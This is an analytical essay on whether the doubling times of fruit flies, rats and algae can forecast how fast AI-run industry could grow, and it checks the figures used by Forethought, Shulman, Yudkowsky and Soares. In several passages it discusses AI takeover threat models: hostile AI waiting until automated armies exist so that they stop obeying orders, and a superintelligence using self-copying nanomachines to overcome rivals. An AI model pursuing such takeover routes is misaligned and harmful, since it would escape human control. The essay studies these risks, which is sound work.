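# Biological doubling times in forecasts of industrial explosion and AI takeover

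## What a doubling time is and why forecasters look at organisms

A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Biologists measure it for bacteria and insects, and economists for national output. Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence use it to describe how fast robots and factories could multiply once AI systems run mines, industrial plants and building sites without human workers. Some expect the doubling time to fall eventually to weeks or days, and they point to fruit flies, rats, bacteria or algae, which already multiply that fast. Others reply that a fast-breeding organism doesn't show how to build an industry.

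### The arithmetic and the terms

Suppose a stock grows at a constant rate r, so that in every short stretch of time it gains in proportion to its present size. If it starts at N₀, its size after a time t is N₀ × e^(rt). The stock has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, and solving for t gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69 / r

A workshop with 100 machines and a growth rate of 0.1 a year therefore has 200 machines after 6.9 years and 400 after another 6.9. T does not depend on the starting size. Ten doublings multiply any stock by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. Official statistics usually give growth as a yearly percentage g, which converts to a rate by r = ln(1 + g). Growth of 9% a year means r = 0.086 and a doubling time of eight years.

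Physical capital means the machines, buildings, robots and infrastructure used to produce things. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from its surroundings, whether an organism, a machine or a whole set of factories. Sets of factories matter most for these forecasts. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers on the transition to advanced AI, observe that a single robot probably could not copy itself. They picture many factories that can reproduce only as a group, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They use the term "industrial explosion" for the very fast growth of physical production that would follow once machines can build more machines without human labour.

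### The figures in dispute

Forethought puts the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years, and the industry's own counts roughly agree. The International Federation of Robotics' *FACTS about ROBOTS* (2020) reports more than 2.4 million industrial robots at work in 2018, and the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million for 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 6.6 years. Growth has slowed. According to the federation's *Record 2.7 Million Robots Work in Factories Around the Globe*, the stock grew by about 85% between 2014 and 2019, which implies a doubling time of 5.6 years, while the 9% growth of 2025 implies eight years.

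These figures measure how many robots factory owners chose to buy in an economy where people still staff the plants that make them, not how fast robots could reproduce. Forethought argues that physical capital grows slowly today because only a small part of it goes into making more capital and because every new factory needs human operators. Without those two limits, the estimated doubling times are considerably shorter. Forethought tentatively suggests about one year for robots that rely on present physical technology and plentiful AI labour. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using US government accounts of what each industry buys from the others.

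Organisms double even faster. Forethought cites doubling times of about six weeks for rats in good conditions and days for fruit flies. Binder notes in the fourth part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae double every couple of hours. The table applies the formula to each figure, taking "days" for fruit flies to mean two days.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
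|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of industrial robots, 2018–2025 | 6.6 years | 0.105 | 66 years |
| Fully automated economy, present methods | about 1 year | 0.69 | 10 years |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 6 | 14 months |
| Fruit flies | 2 days | 126 | 20 days |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | 2 hours | about 3,000 | 20 hours |

The last column assumes that resources never run out, which is never true for long with organisms. A rat population doubles every six weeks only while it has enough food and space.

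### Why the speed matters

When two rivals grow at the same constant rate and one starts earlier, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T), where L is the length of the head start and T the doubling time. In Binder's example, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly gives the leader four times the production. If the economy grew only as fast as the robot stock has recently, the same head start would give 23% more production. If it doubled as fast as a rat population, the factor would be more than 160,000, though shortages of energy and materials would slow the leader long before that. Binder links output to military strength because an automated economy could produce artillery shells and drones in proportion to its size and would need few people to make or use them.

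If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines what happens if growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In its simplest model, a country's output follows Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Output at level Y then takes 1/(2kY) to double, so a country with twice the output doubles in half the time, and a modest lead can grow until the leader produces nearly everything. Forethought connects this outcome with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

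The same article acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a leader with less than half of world output could not outgrow the rest if the rest kept trading. Lagging countries also copy technology, and they can take apart any robot the leader sells abroad. Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing and tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

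The speed of an industrial explosion also bears on whether AI systems could take power from people. Forethought argues that many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control, so a faster industrial explosion would, other things equal, allow a takeover sooner. Going from a thousand robots to a billion takes about twenty doublings. If each doubling took a year, governments would have about two decades to notice and respond. At six weeks per doubling they would have a little over two years, and at two days about forty days. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses algae in the argument about takeover. It describes them as microscopic, solar-powered factories that already copy themselves, in response to readers who find such machines fantastical.

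One reader commented on *The Industrial Explosion* that a sufficiently strong superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would not need an industrial explosion to take over. On that view, the doubling time of ordinary robots matters mainly in futures where AI is about as capable as the best human experts and has to build up industry to become more capable.

### Where the comparison comes from

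The comparison is older than the current forecasts. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, including its instructions. Later writers applied the idea to space travel. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, describes how Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that any intelligent species would send out self-copying probes, and concluded from their absence that no such species exists. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made speed central. In a 1986 passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), he imagined a molecular replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions. One such device working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but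 if every copy also made copies, the total would pass 68 billion (2³⁶). Drexler also used biology to defend the rate of a million atoms a second, pointing to enzymes that process almost that many molecules in the same time.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed, and found that larger replicators generally take longer to copy themselves. The artificial systems include a 100-ton lunar factory that NASA proposed in the early 1980s, with a replication time of one year, and a 443-ton interstellar probe that would need almost 54 years. They also include a small replicator made of LEGO parts that had worked in an experiment. It copied itself surprisingly fast for its size, which Freitas and Merkle attributed to its simplicity, since it only had to assemble a few ready-made parts rather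 than start from raw material.

### Four claims that one organism can serve

Forecasters use biological doubling times, such as two days for a population of fruit flies, in four ways, and they do not always say which use they mean.

The most modest use of organisms is as an existence proof, an actual example showing that something is possible, but not how to build it or how long that would take. The fly proves that a physical thing with a brain and muscles can double in two days. One well-measured population is enough to rebut anyone who calls such speeds impossible. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, for example, one commenter argued that a solar-powered factory could not double faster than its panels repay the energy that went into making them. Another replied that no law of physics requires this payback to take a year rather than a day or two, and cited duckweed,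 a fast-growing water plant, as an example. The second commenter conceded that the objection holds for present solar technology.

A much stronger claim is that the fly's two days is the shortest doubling time any technology could ever reach. No list of organisms can establish this, because engineers might still build a machine that doubles faster than all of them. The claim needs either a reason to think that evolution has already pushed reproduction to a physical limit or a calculation that starts from physics. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes the second approach. It starts with the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy used to build it, because an economy cannot keep growing faster than its power supply can reproduce itself. It mentions algae only near the end, as a sign that replication in general can be faster than its result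 for solar power.

Other writers treat the doubling times of the same organisms as a speed that machines would exceed. Freitas and Merkle wrote that biological systems may serve as "useful benchmarks of the minimum performance" to expect from artificial replicators. This claim needs evidence that engineers can build machines that copy themselves faster than organisms do, and that those machines would still do the work an economy requires. In their book, they thought it likely that molecular machines could be ten to a hundred times more efficient than organisms of equal size, though with higher power density. But the molecular assembler they designed was at least a thousand times too slow to match biology.

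If machines will double in less than two days, then two days cannot be the fastest possible doubling time. Forecasters have confused these two claims, partly because an upper bound on speed is a lower bound on time. Forethought offered "days or weeks" as an upper bound on how fast robot doublings could become. In the comments, a reader said that "lower bound" would have made more sense, since evolution had no reason to find the best possible doubling time, just as the cheetah doesn't set the limit on how fast a robot can run. A co-author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong and now thought the true limit could lie on either side of the biological figure, since machines might outperform evolution, or something as limited as a fly might be unable to rebuild an economy.

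The last use of organisms is as a reference class, the set of known cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate. That estimate shapes the forecaster's prior, the probability they give each outcome before looking at evidence specific to the case. This use treats the fly's two-day doubling time as an estimate of what will probably happen, so it needs more support than the other uses. The forecaster has to show that organisms resemble an automated industry in whatever determines the speed of copying, and that they do so more closely than other candidates, such as past industries.

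A calculation from the same comment thread shows how much depends on the choice. The commenter imagined AI-designed organisms the size of fruit flies that could later merge into large working bodies. Starting with a thousand of them at one milligram each, and doubling every two days, the population would reach the mass of ten billion 100-kilogram robots in about 100 days. The arithmetic is right, because the mass has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁵, which takes fifty doublings. Fifty doublings would take almost six years at a rat's pace, and fifty years at the one-year doubling time in the automated-economy estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls this problem "reference class tennis" in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), meaning that each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Epoch AI accepts fruit flies as an existence proof but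 regards them as weak evidence for anything further.

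## The view that fruit flies and rats show how fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar make the fullest argument for using animals to estimate how fast robots could ultimately multiply. They present *The Industrial Explosion* as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They argue that the first automated factories would double in one year, and that doubling times could later fall to the days or weeks that flies and rats take. They respond to the worry that robots would fill the Earth before industry grew that fast with a calculation based on how manufactured goods get cheaper.

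### Three stages

In the first of Forethought's three stages, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct it. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and the AI coaches them in real time and reorganises whole factories around what it learns. Forethought expects a gain of about 2× from more productive workers, since the best in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. It expects another 3× from better-run firms and 2× from people who move to manual work after AI takes over their office jobs. Multiplied together, these gains come to 12×, which Forethought rounds to ten. Output therefore doubles a little over three times in this stage, but it can't rise further because people can only work so efficiently.

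In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers. Factories then make the machines that staff and equip more factories, so growth can drive further growth. The third stage begins when the machines reach physical limits on how fast they can build large objects. Very small machines then build things at the atomic scale. Forethought expects industry to move toward smaller machines because small things are quicker to build. Bacteria copy themselves faster than larger organisms do, and a small object has more surface area for its volume, so it can take in more material per gram.

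### The first doubling

The one-year estimate applies to the start of the second stage and assumes current physical technology run by cheap AI labour. Forethought derives the estimate in two ways.

The first way compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Davidson and Hadshar write "bn" for both, which doesn't affect the ratio). At that rate, factories take about 2.1 years to produce as much value as their capital is worth, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as a doubling time of two years. If each new machine immediately started making more machines, growth would compound and the doubling time would be 0.69 × 2.1, or 1.4 years. The summary table in the appendix inverts the formula, dividing yearly value added by capital, which gives a growth rate instead of a doubling time. The worked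 examples do the calculation correctly.

The authors then adjust their estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated plants can run through the night, and the authors think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They scaled this factor down from the combined 6× of the earlier gains, 2× for better workers and 3× for better-run firms, because new factories are hard to build quickly. They settle on a doubling time of roughly one year or less. The ratio of output to capital covers only manufacturing, while a self-copying economy would also have to copy its mines and power stations. Binder's input-output estimate includes other industries and also comes out at about a year.

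The second method, to which Forethought gives less weight, starts from the price of a humanoid robot. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, works three times as many hours as an American labourer paid $40,000 a year, and is twice as productive per hour. It earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Forethought considers this too simple, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory normally pays for itself over ten years and now has to do so in one, its cost per robot rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all. With these two corrections, the estimate rises to one or two years, but cheaper AI labour brings it back to a year or less.

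The main text puts the doubling time at "on the order of a year". The appendix's final estimate is more cautious, at "a few years, rather than months or decades". Either would be much shorter than the six years the world's robot stock most recently took to double, and much longer than a fruit fly population takes.

### Why animals with brains

To find the maximum speed, Forethought asks what a replicator would have to do to be useful to people. Besides copying itself, it would have to make the machines that make all the other machines in a modern economy. The authors imagine two designs. One has something like animal instincts, which under certain conditions make it stop copying itself and start building increasingly complex machines. The other takes instructions from AI systems on what to build.

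The authors pass over bacteria because of this requirement. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are so simple that they might never produce complex machines. The authors look instead for the fastest-breeding organisms with brains, which might be capable of sophisticated behaviour in response to what they sense. Fruit flies double in days, but they are weak, not very clever and perhaps too limited to rebuild an economy. The authors therefore add rats, which double in about six weeks, as a more conservative example.

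A brain matters for the first design but much less for the second, where an AI system elsewhere supplies the intelligence and the replicator mainly needs a way to receive orders. Flies have no way to receive orders, as the authors concede in a footnote, and they have no instinct for building machines. A bacterium-sized machine with a receiver would fit the second design at least as well as a fly, and nothing in the argument rules it out. The authors also note that evolution searched blindly, which is why others think engineers could outdo the animals.

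They conclude from the fly and the rat that days or weeks seem reasonable for the fastest robot doublings. That range is based only on the animals' breeding rates, so those rates are worth checking.

### Checking the fly and the rat

In the footnote on flies, two flies become 202 after eight days. This 101-fold growth is about 6.7 doublings (2^6.7 ≈ 101), or one every 1.2 days. The calculation treats the whole brood as being produced all at once, but real flies keep laying eggs, and their first daughters start laying before the mothers have stopped.

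Ecologists handle overlapping generations with the Euler-Lotka equation:

1 = Σ l(x) × m(x) × e^(−rx)

The sum runs over every age x, where l(x) is the share of newborn females that survive to age x and m(x) is the number of daughters a female has at that age. The last factor, e^(−rx), accounts for population growth, because mothers who are now x days old were born when the population was e^(−rx) times its present size. The growth rate is the value of r that makes the sum equal one.

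The count of 202 flies fits a pair that lays 100 eggs a day, none of which die, with seven days from egg to laying adult. The eggs from the first two days of laying would then be grown by day eight. Half of them are female, so each mother has 50 daughters a day from the age of seven days. If she never stops laying, the sum comes to

1 = 50 × e^(−7r) / (1 − e^(−r))

and r = 0.66 a day. The doubling time is 1.05 days, slightly shorter than the footnote's figure. Continued laying makes so little difference because early daughters count for most. The first day's eggs supply almost half of the sum and the first two days' nearly three-quarters. For the same reason, doubling the number of eggs would only cut the doubling time to 0.93 days, while doubling the wait before the first egg would lengthen it to 1.9.

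No real population grows this fast. With 11 days to the first egg, 50 eggs a day and one fly in five dying before adulthood, the equation gives a doubling time of 1.8 days. Growth rates measured in laboratory populations of Drosophila, the fruit fly genus, are mostly around 0.2 to 0.4 a day, which means doubling every 1.7 to 3.5 days. The footnote's estimate is therefore optimistic by a factor of up to about three, though doubling still takes only days.

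The doubling time for rats comes from a biology textbook by India's National Council of Educational Research and Training, which writes the country's model school textbooks. The book gives the Norway rat a growth rate of 0.015. If that rate is per day, the population doubles in 46 days, or 6.6 weeks. The figure is plausible. If females had litters of eight, the first at 12 weeks old and another every five weeks after that, and no rat ever died, the population would double in a little over four weeks, so 6.6 weeks leaves room for some deaths.

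### The experience curve

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that robots might fill the Earth before the technology improved enough for them to multiply as fast as rats. Forethought answers with an experience curve, the observed tendency of unit cost to fall by a steady fraction each time cumulative production doubles.

Forethought assumes that when robots become twice as easy to make, they multiply twice as fast. It then estimates how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. In the research it collects, the figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between two and ten for energy industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips, which it sets aside as a famous outlier. The only estimate for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. Forethought settles on a range of one to five.

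Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when the paper was written. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and 5% of that could power 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as the human body, at 100 watts each. That leaves room for production to grow by a factor of 10⁹.

If cost halves with every k doublings, and production grows by a factor S, the doubling time falls from its starting value T₀ to

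T = T₀ × S^(−1/k)

The table uses T₀ = 1 year and S = 10⁹. Forethought rounds the final speeds to "a few days", "a few hours" and "less than a second". It does not calculate the last column, which adds up the time taken by all the doublings on the way.

| Doublings of production needed to halve the cost (k) | Final doubling time | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 7.1 years |
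| 3 | 9 hours | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 1.4 years |
| No improvement | 1 year | 30 years |

The third row is absurd. Light travels less than the diameter of the Earth in 0.03 seconds, so a signal could not cross the planet in the time it took the world's factories to double. Yet the row follows from the low end of the paper's range, and from the only estimate specific to robots. The formula allows this result because it sets no minimum doubling time. The price of a robot can keep falling towards zero without breaking any law of physics, but machines still have to move material and get rid of heat, and both take time. A curve fitted to costs cannot show when those delays begin to set the doubling time. If the method fails at k = 1, its answer of nine hours at k = 3 is somewhat suspect too, since nothing in the formula marks where it stops being valid.

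So the curve can at most suggest that improvement would continue until industry hit a limit set by something else. The authors use it in roughly this way, to argue that the Earth has enough room for technology to reach biological speeds.

Suppose doubling times follow the k = 3 curve in the middle row but can never fall below two days, the doubling time of a fly population. Growing a billionfold then takes about a week longer than with no limit, because the early, slow doublings account for nearly all of the 4.3 years. If rats set the limit, at six weeks, the total rises to 6.2 years. The first doubling time and the slope of the curve therefore matter more for forecasting when robots will fill the Earth than whether flies are the right comparison.

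This calculation has one big uncertainty, which its authors acknowledge. It follows humanoid robots but ignores factories and infrastructure, and any of these that improved more slowly and had no substitute would hold back everything else. Power supply shows how much this could matter, since robots cannot multiply for long without power. Humanity already uses energy at a rate of around 10¹³ watts, so expanding to the same 5% of sunlight means growing about a thousandfold, with far fewer doublings to learn from than robots would have. If power stations also started at a one-year doubling time and improved at the rates Forethought lists for energy industries, they would end up doubling every 12 days at best and every six months at worst. Only the fast end of that range counts as "days or weeks".

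### Carl Shulman's earlier version

The independent researcher Carl Shulman, whose work on AI progress Davidson had earlier built on, argued two years before that robots could double in number within months. His reasoning, which he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2023 in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, resembles Forethought's second method. A $50,000 robot that did a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year would pay for itself in months. Shulman then distinguished financial payback from physical copying. An economy that doubles in a year can't spread the cost of a factory over ten years, so its capital costs rise perhaps tenfold. He expected savings from mass production and AI management to offset this, leaving a doubling time of less than a year at first and of months soon after.

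He also thought the first robots would come from the car industry, which makes more than 60 million vehicles a year. If it built the same mass of robots instead, it would produce about a billion human-sized ones a year. Until then, AI systems would direct human workers through phones and headsets, much as in Forethought's first stage.

None of this depends on biology, which came up when Shulman added that doubling times of months need not be the limit of technology and Patel asked him what biological doubling times implied. Shulman said that some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes, which he called absurdly fast, but they eat food that something else provides, and the equipment needed to supply them might take longer to copy. The fastest cyanobacteria live on sunlight and double in a day in ideal conditions. Fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks, and they interested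 him because they also build brains. He concluded only that "it's possible for systems to reproduce at least this fast."

Shulman thought the difficulty of copying information into a fly's brain was a more serious problem than the fly's weakness. A brain grows by cell division and forms many of its connections at random, so no two are alike and none has a built-in way to load data. A new computer chip can run a copy of an existing AI at once, while a new brain has to learn from scratch. Even if biotechnology could grow computing tissue as fast as flies grow brains, the tissue would be worth less than a chip unless someone could copy information into it. Forethought's footnote about flies and instructions makes a narrower version of this point. Shulman was willing to bet that technology could go beyond biology in some important ways, but he preferred not to rely on that because he thought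 less controversial premises led to many of the same conclusions.

A year later, Shulman gave a longer list in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He now put the doubling time of cyanobacteria at 12 hours and that of duckweed at a couple of days, and said fruit flies could multiply a hundredfold "over a matter of weeks". A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so if it takes two to four weeks, the flies double every two to four days. That is close to what laboratories measure and slower than the figure in Forethought's footnote. Shulman again inferred only that such speeds are physically possible. He based his own estimates on the payback times of chips, robots and solar panels, and he thought energy could reach a doubling time of about one month after further improvement.

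His host, Rob Wiblin, then objected that larger and more complicated organisms double more slowly in nature. Insects might take a week and mice a couple of months, while human populations grow by about 4% a year at best, which is a doubling time of 18 years. An economy that makes computer chips from many different materials is more complicated than any of these organisms, so perhaps it should take years too. The objection also applies to Forethought, which moves from flies to rats on the grounds that flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy. Humans are the only animal that has built one, so the same reasoning would move Forethought from rats to humans and raise the doubling time from six weeks to 18 years.

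Shulman agreed that the trend is real but gave two reasons why machines might escape it. The first is that large wild animals spend most of their energy finding food. When farmers provide unlimited food, specially bred chickens grow far heavier in six weeks than a wild adult. The second is that humans also multiply slowly because each child needs years of learning, whereas developers train an AI once and copy it. The second reason is strong because it removes most of what makes humans so much slower than other mammals of their size. The first is weaker because the chickens show only how fast one animal can gain weight when people grow its feed, and a population of chickens still has to wait for its hens to mature. Neither reason addresses Wiblin's point about the number of different materials and parts, which AI training does not reduce.

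Shulman also connected the speed of copying to a takeover. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he told Patel that AI systems hostile to people might wait while governments that distrusted one another built automated armies the AI systems could use. If factories multiplied quickly, most of those armies could be only months old when they stopped obeying orders. Doublings that take months are fast enough for this scenario, so it does not depend on robots multiplying as fast as fruit flies.

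### Weekly doubling

In January 2026, Davidson returned to the subject in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation of nearly three hours with his colleague there, the philosopher Will MacAskill. They discussed the case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources would impose. They kept the three stages but called the second "autonomous replicators" and the third "atomically precise manufacturing". They also discussed why the case for self-reinforcing improvement might be stronger for physical industry than for software.

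A doubling time of one week falls between those of the fly and the rat, and is close to the six days implied by the experience curve if production must double five times to halve the cost. Natural limits would prevent an economy from doubling every week for long. In 30 weeks, the number of humanoid robots would grow from 100,000 to the most that Forethought thinks the Earth could power. Energy use would rise from its present level to 5% of incoming sunlight in about ten weeks.

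## The view that a superintelligence would match or beat living things

Forethought used the breeding rates of flies and rats to estimate the fastest rate at which robots could multiply. The reader who objected that evolution had no reason to find the best possible doubling time thought the whole article underrated superintelligence. This reader argued that if evolution could produce a fly, a superintelligence could probably design something better, so machines should at least match the breeding rates of organisms and would probably exceed them.

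The argument depends on evolution being a poor designer, and on that weakness extending to the speed of reproduction. Evidence for the first point is easier to find than for the second.

### How good a designer is evolution?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue for this view in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They ask why flesh is weaker than steel when the bonds between carbon atoms are about as strong as those between iron atoms. They answer that natural selection can reach only some of the designs that physics allows, because it modifies what already exists and is poor at producing improvements that need several changes at once. If five gene variants each occur in 10% of a population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five, so the combination has almost no chance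 of spreading even if it is very useful. The giraffe's laryngeal nerve is fifteen feet long because it runs down the neck, around the aorta and back up, a route inherited from fish, in which it was direct.

They also argue that selection is slow. A mutation that gives its bearers 3% more offspring takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, they write, and 2,763 generations in a population of a million. The second number is a slip. Yudkowsky gave the formula in an essay of 2007, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*:

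generations = 2 × ln(N) / s

Here N is the population size and s is the advantage. With N at a million and s at 0.03, the answer is 921. The figure of 2,763 is for a 1% advantage, as in the essay.

The slip matters less than the formula's use of generations as its unit, because fast breeders have short generations. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in rich food, so 768 generations take less than 11 days. Even for a population of 10²⁰ bacteria, the formula gives about six weeks. Wild bacteria go hungry much of the time and divide far less often, but they have had billions of years to evolve. Slow selection is therefore a poor explanation for a bacterium that divides more slowly than it could, though it may explain the giraffe's nerve.

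Selection also acts more strongly on some traits than on others. Few giraffes die because their laryngeal nerve is longer than it needs to be, whereas a bacterium that divides faster than its neighbours on the same patch of food leaves more descendants. Evolution should therefore have done relatively well at shortening doubling times, at least in microbes.

The other part of the argument holds up better. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that proteins fold mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. They think this made proteins easy to evolve, because a small mutation often yields a slightly different shape that still works. An engineer does not have to start from protein. If faster copying requires stiffer materials or a different mechanism, bacteria could compete forever without evolving either.

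Yudkowsky and Soares also list machines that already outdo living things. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. But engineers achieved this partly because their machines, unlike organisms, don't have to reproduce. A supply chain of many firms builds each aircraft. These examples show that designers can beat evolution at lifting and switching, though nobody has yet beaten it at self-copying from raw materials, which is the ability in question.

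### Possibility, speed and takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares make separate claims about what is possible, how fast it could happen, and whether an AI could use it to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case that this is possible with the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by following coded instructions. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all use essentially the same ribosomes to make very different bodies. Some of the proteins help build materials other than protein, such as bone. So microscopic factories that follow instructions to make a wide range of products already exist, and algae are an example that runs on sunlight and copies itself. They expect a superintelligence to use ribosomes to make better tools, then use those tools to build with stronger materials.

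Biology gives no examples of that last step, so Yudkowsky and Soares turn to exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether a technology that can't yet be built could work, and by what route. One of their examples is an artificial red blood cell that Freitas analysed in 1998. He calculated that a tiny diamond or corundum container could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, and that filled to only 1,000, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design may not work, but argue that engineers need only one design that does, however many others fail. Their argument is a good reason to doubt claims that a technology can never be built, but it is much weaker evidence about when one will be, because every failed attempt takes time.

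For its estimate of how fast machines could multiply, *If Anyone Builds It* relies on Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), which analyses machines that would build objects by moving molecules into place. According to its supplement, such machines could double in number every hour. It also cites a calculation by Freitas that machines about a micrometre across, living on sunlight and air, could darken the sky in less than three days. The two figures roughly agree. Covering the Earth's surface with machines that each shade one square micrometre would take about 5 × 10²⁶ of them, or 89 doublings from a single machine. To finish in three days, they would have to double every 49 minutes.

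An hour is about half the doubling time of the fastest algae but three times that of *E. coli*. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some organisms are faster and call Drexler's calculation conservative. So at their own figure, machines would match the speed of microbes rather than beat it. The improvement they describe is mostly in what the machines could do, since the machines could use stronger materials than protein and combine into structures as large as power plants.

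On takeover, they argue that an AI with this technology and a lead of a few months could overcome every competitor, human or artificial. But they also write that the book's argument does not depend on this technology. The book's takeover story deliberately leaves out the general ability to build with atomic precision, because they think a superintelligence could win without so large an advantage. Proving hourly doubling impossible would therefore rule out one route to takeover without refuting their main argument. Even if hourly doubling is possible, it would still have to be shown that an AI would want to take over.

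### The problem of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that early superintelligent systems might not be able to build what physics permits. Their best guess is that these systems could, because the work seems to them to be mostly thinking. They expect an AI on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, and they expect experiments to slow the AI down only somewhat.

A reader debating a related proposal for engineered organisms gave a strong reason to doubt this view. A programmer can find a bug, fix it and run the new version within hours, but a fault in an engineered organism may not appear until the organism has lived for weeks or months, however quickly its designer thinks. If a design needs 20 rounds of correction and each takes two months to test, the work lasts more than three years, during which the AI could do as much thinking as a human would in over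 30,000 years. Running tests in parallel would help, but some faults only become visible after engineers fix earlier ones.

The proponent of the organisms answered that AI systems would first build simulations good enough to find most faults without experiments, then use physical tests mainly to correct the simulations. The critic compared this to training a weather model only on British data and using it to forecast American weather, and said that two more centuries of work on the British data would help, but perhaps not enough. The proponent replied that a good simulation would start from general laws of physics and chemistry, which hold everywhere, as well as from records of past cases.

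That reply is convincing for a single molecule, where the laws are known and the number of atoms is manageable, but less so for a whole animal, whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of interacting cells. The two sides disagree mainly about how far calculation can replace experiment, and a fly's doubling time doesn't help answer that question.

### Engineered flies that merge into robots

The organisms in that debate were the fly-sized ones whose total mass would reach a billion tonnes after fifty doublings. Their proponent suggested them as a more cautious alternative to nanotechnology, because animals already turn feed into working muscle and do not depend on global supply chains.

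In this proposal, AI systems design the DNA, and laboratories use scarce equipment to make the first thousand creatures. These multiply on cheap feed for 100 days. The "flies" then gather and go through something like metamorphosis, which turns each 100 kilograms of them into one large robot within weeks. Computers elsewhere control the robots, which build ordinary mines, power stations and factories. The proponent thought this could happen within one or two years once AI systems were doing research about a hundred times faster than people. That allows for 100 to 200 years of research at human speed, so breeding is a small part of the schedule.

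The schedule assumes that breeding never slows, and if each doubling took one day longer, the total would rise by 50 days. At the rates measured in most laboratory fly populations, the flies would need between 85 and 175 days. The exact figure hardly matters to the argument, because even half a year would be extremely fast.

Engineered flies might not keep up with natural ones, however. Bacteria that carry extra genes for making a product grow more slowly than bacteria that don't. In Imperial College London's *E. coli rewired to control growth*, the bioengineer Tom Ellis compares them to a hiker who suddenly has to carry a heavy backpack. The cells that make the most product are at the greatest disadvantage in a shared vat. In the time engineered flies took to double fifty times, a mutant line that lost its robot-building genes and grew 10% faster as a result would double 55 times, and its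 share of the population would rise about thirtyfold. Ellis and his colleagues built a feedback system that helps engineered bacteria manage the burden of their extra genes, and flies might keep their robot-building genes switched off until it was time to merge.

Feed is a harder limit. Fruit flies cannot live on straw, which one critic of the proposal thought would be an easy source of biomass because the world's rice fields leave about a billion tonnes of it a year, which would cost around $165 billion. Farmed crickets eat roughly two kilograms of feed for every kilogram they gain. If the engineered flies did as well, a billion tonnes of them would need two billion tonnes of feed, about two-thirds of the world's annual cereal harvest. Half of that feed would have to arrive during the last two days, at about 60 times the average rate at which farmers harvest cereals.

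A large stockpile could cover that once. The world's grain stores hold a little under a billion tonnes, enough to bring the flies to within about one doubling of the target if people gave up that grain. The proponent also expected the finished workforce to keep doubling every two days, subject to supplies of raw materials and to how fast it could build power plants and factories. Since the raw material here is feed, its supply would limit growth immediately.

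### Davidson's objections and the answers

Davidson replied that he knew of no metamorphosis that joins separate animals. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly by changing the form of a single body, whereas 100 million flies would have to merge to make a 100-kilogram robot. Nobody in the discussion gave a natural example. The closest may be the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. When food runs out, about 100,000 of its separate cells crawl together and form a slug a few millimetres long. However, these are single cells, with no shells, guts or nerves to take apart first.

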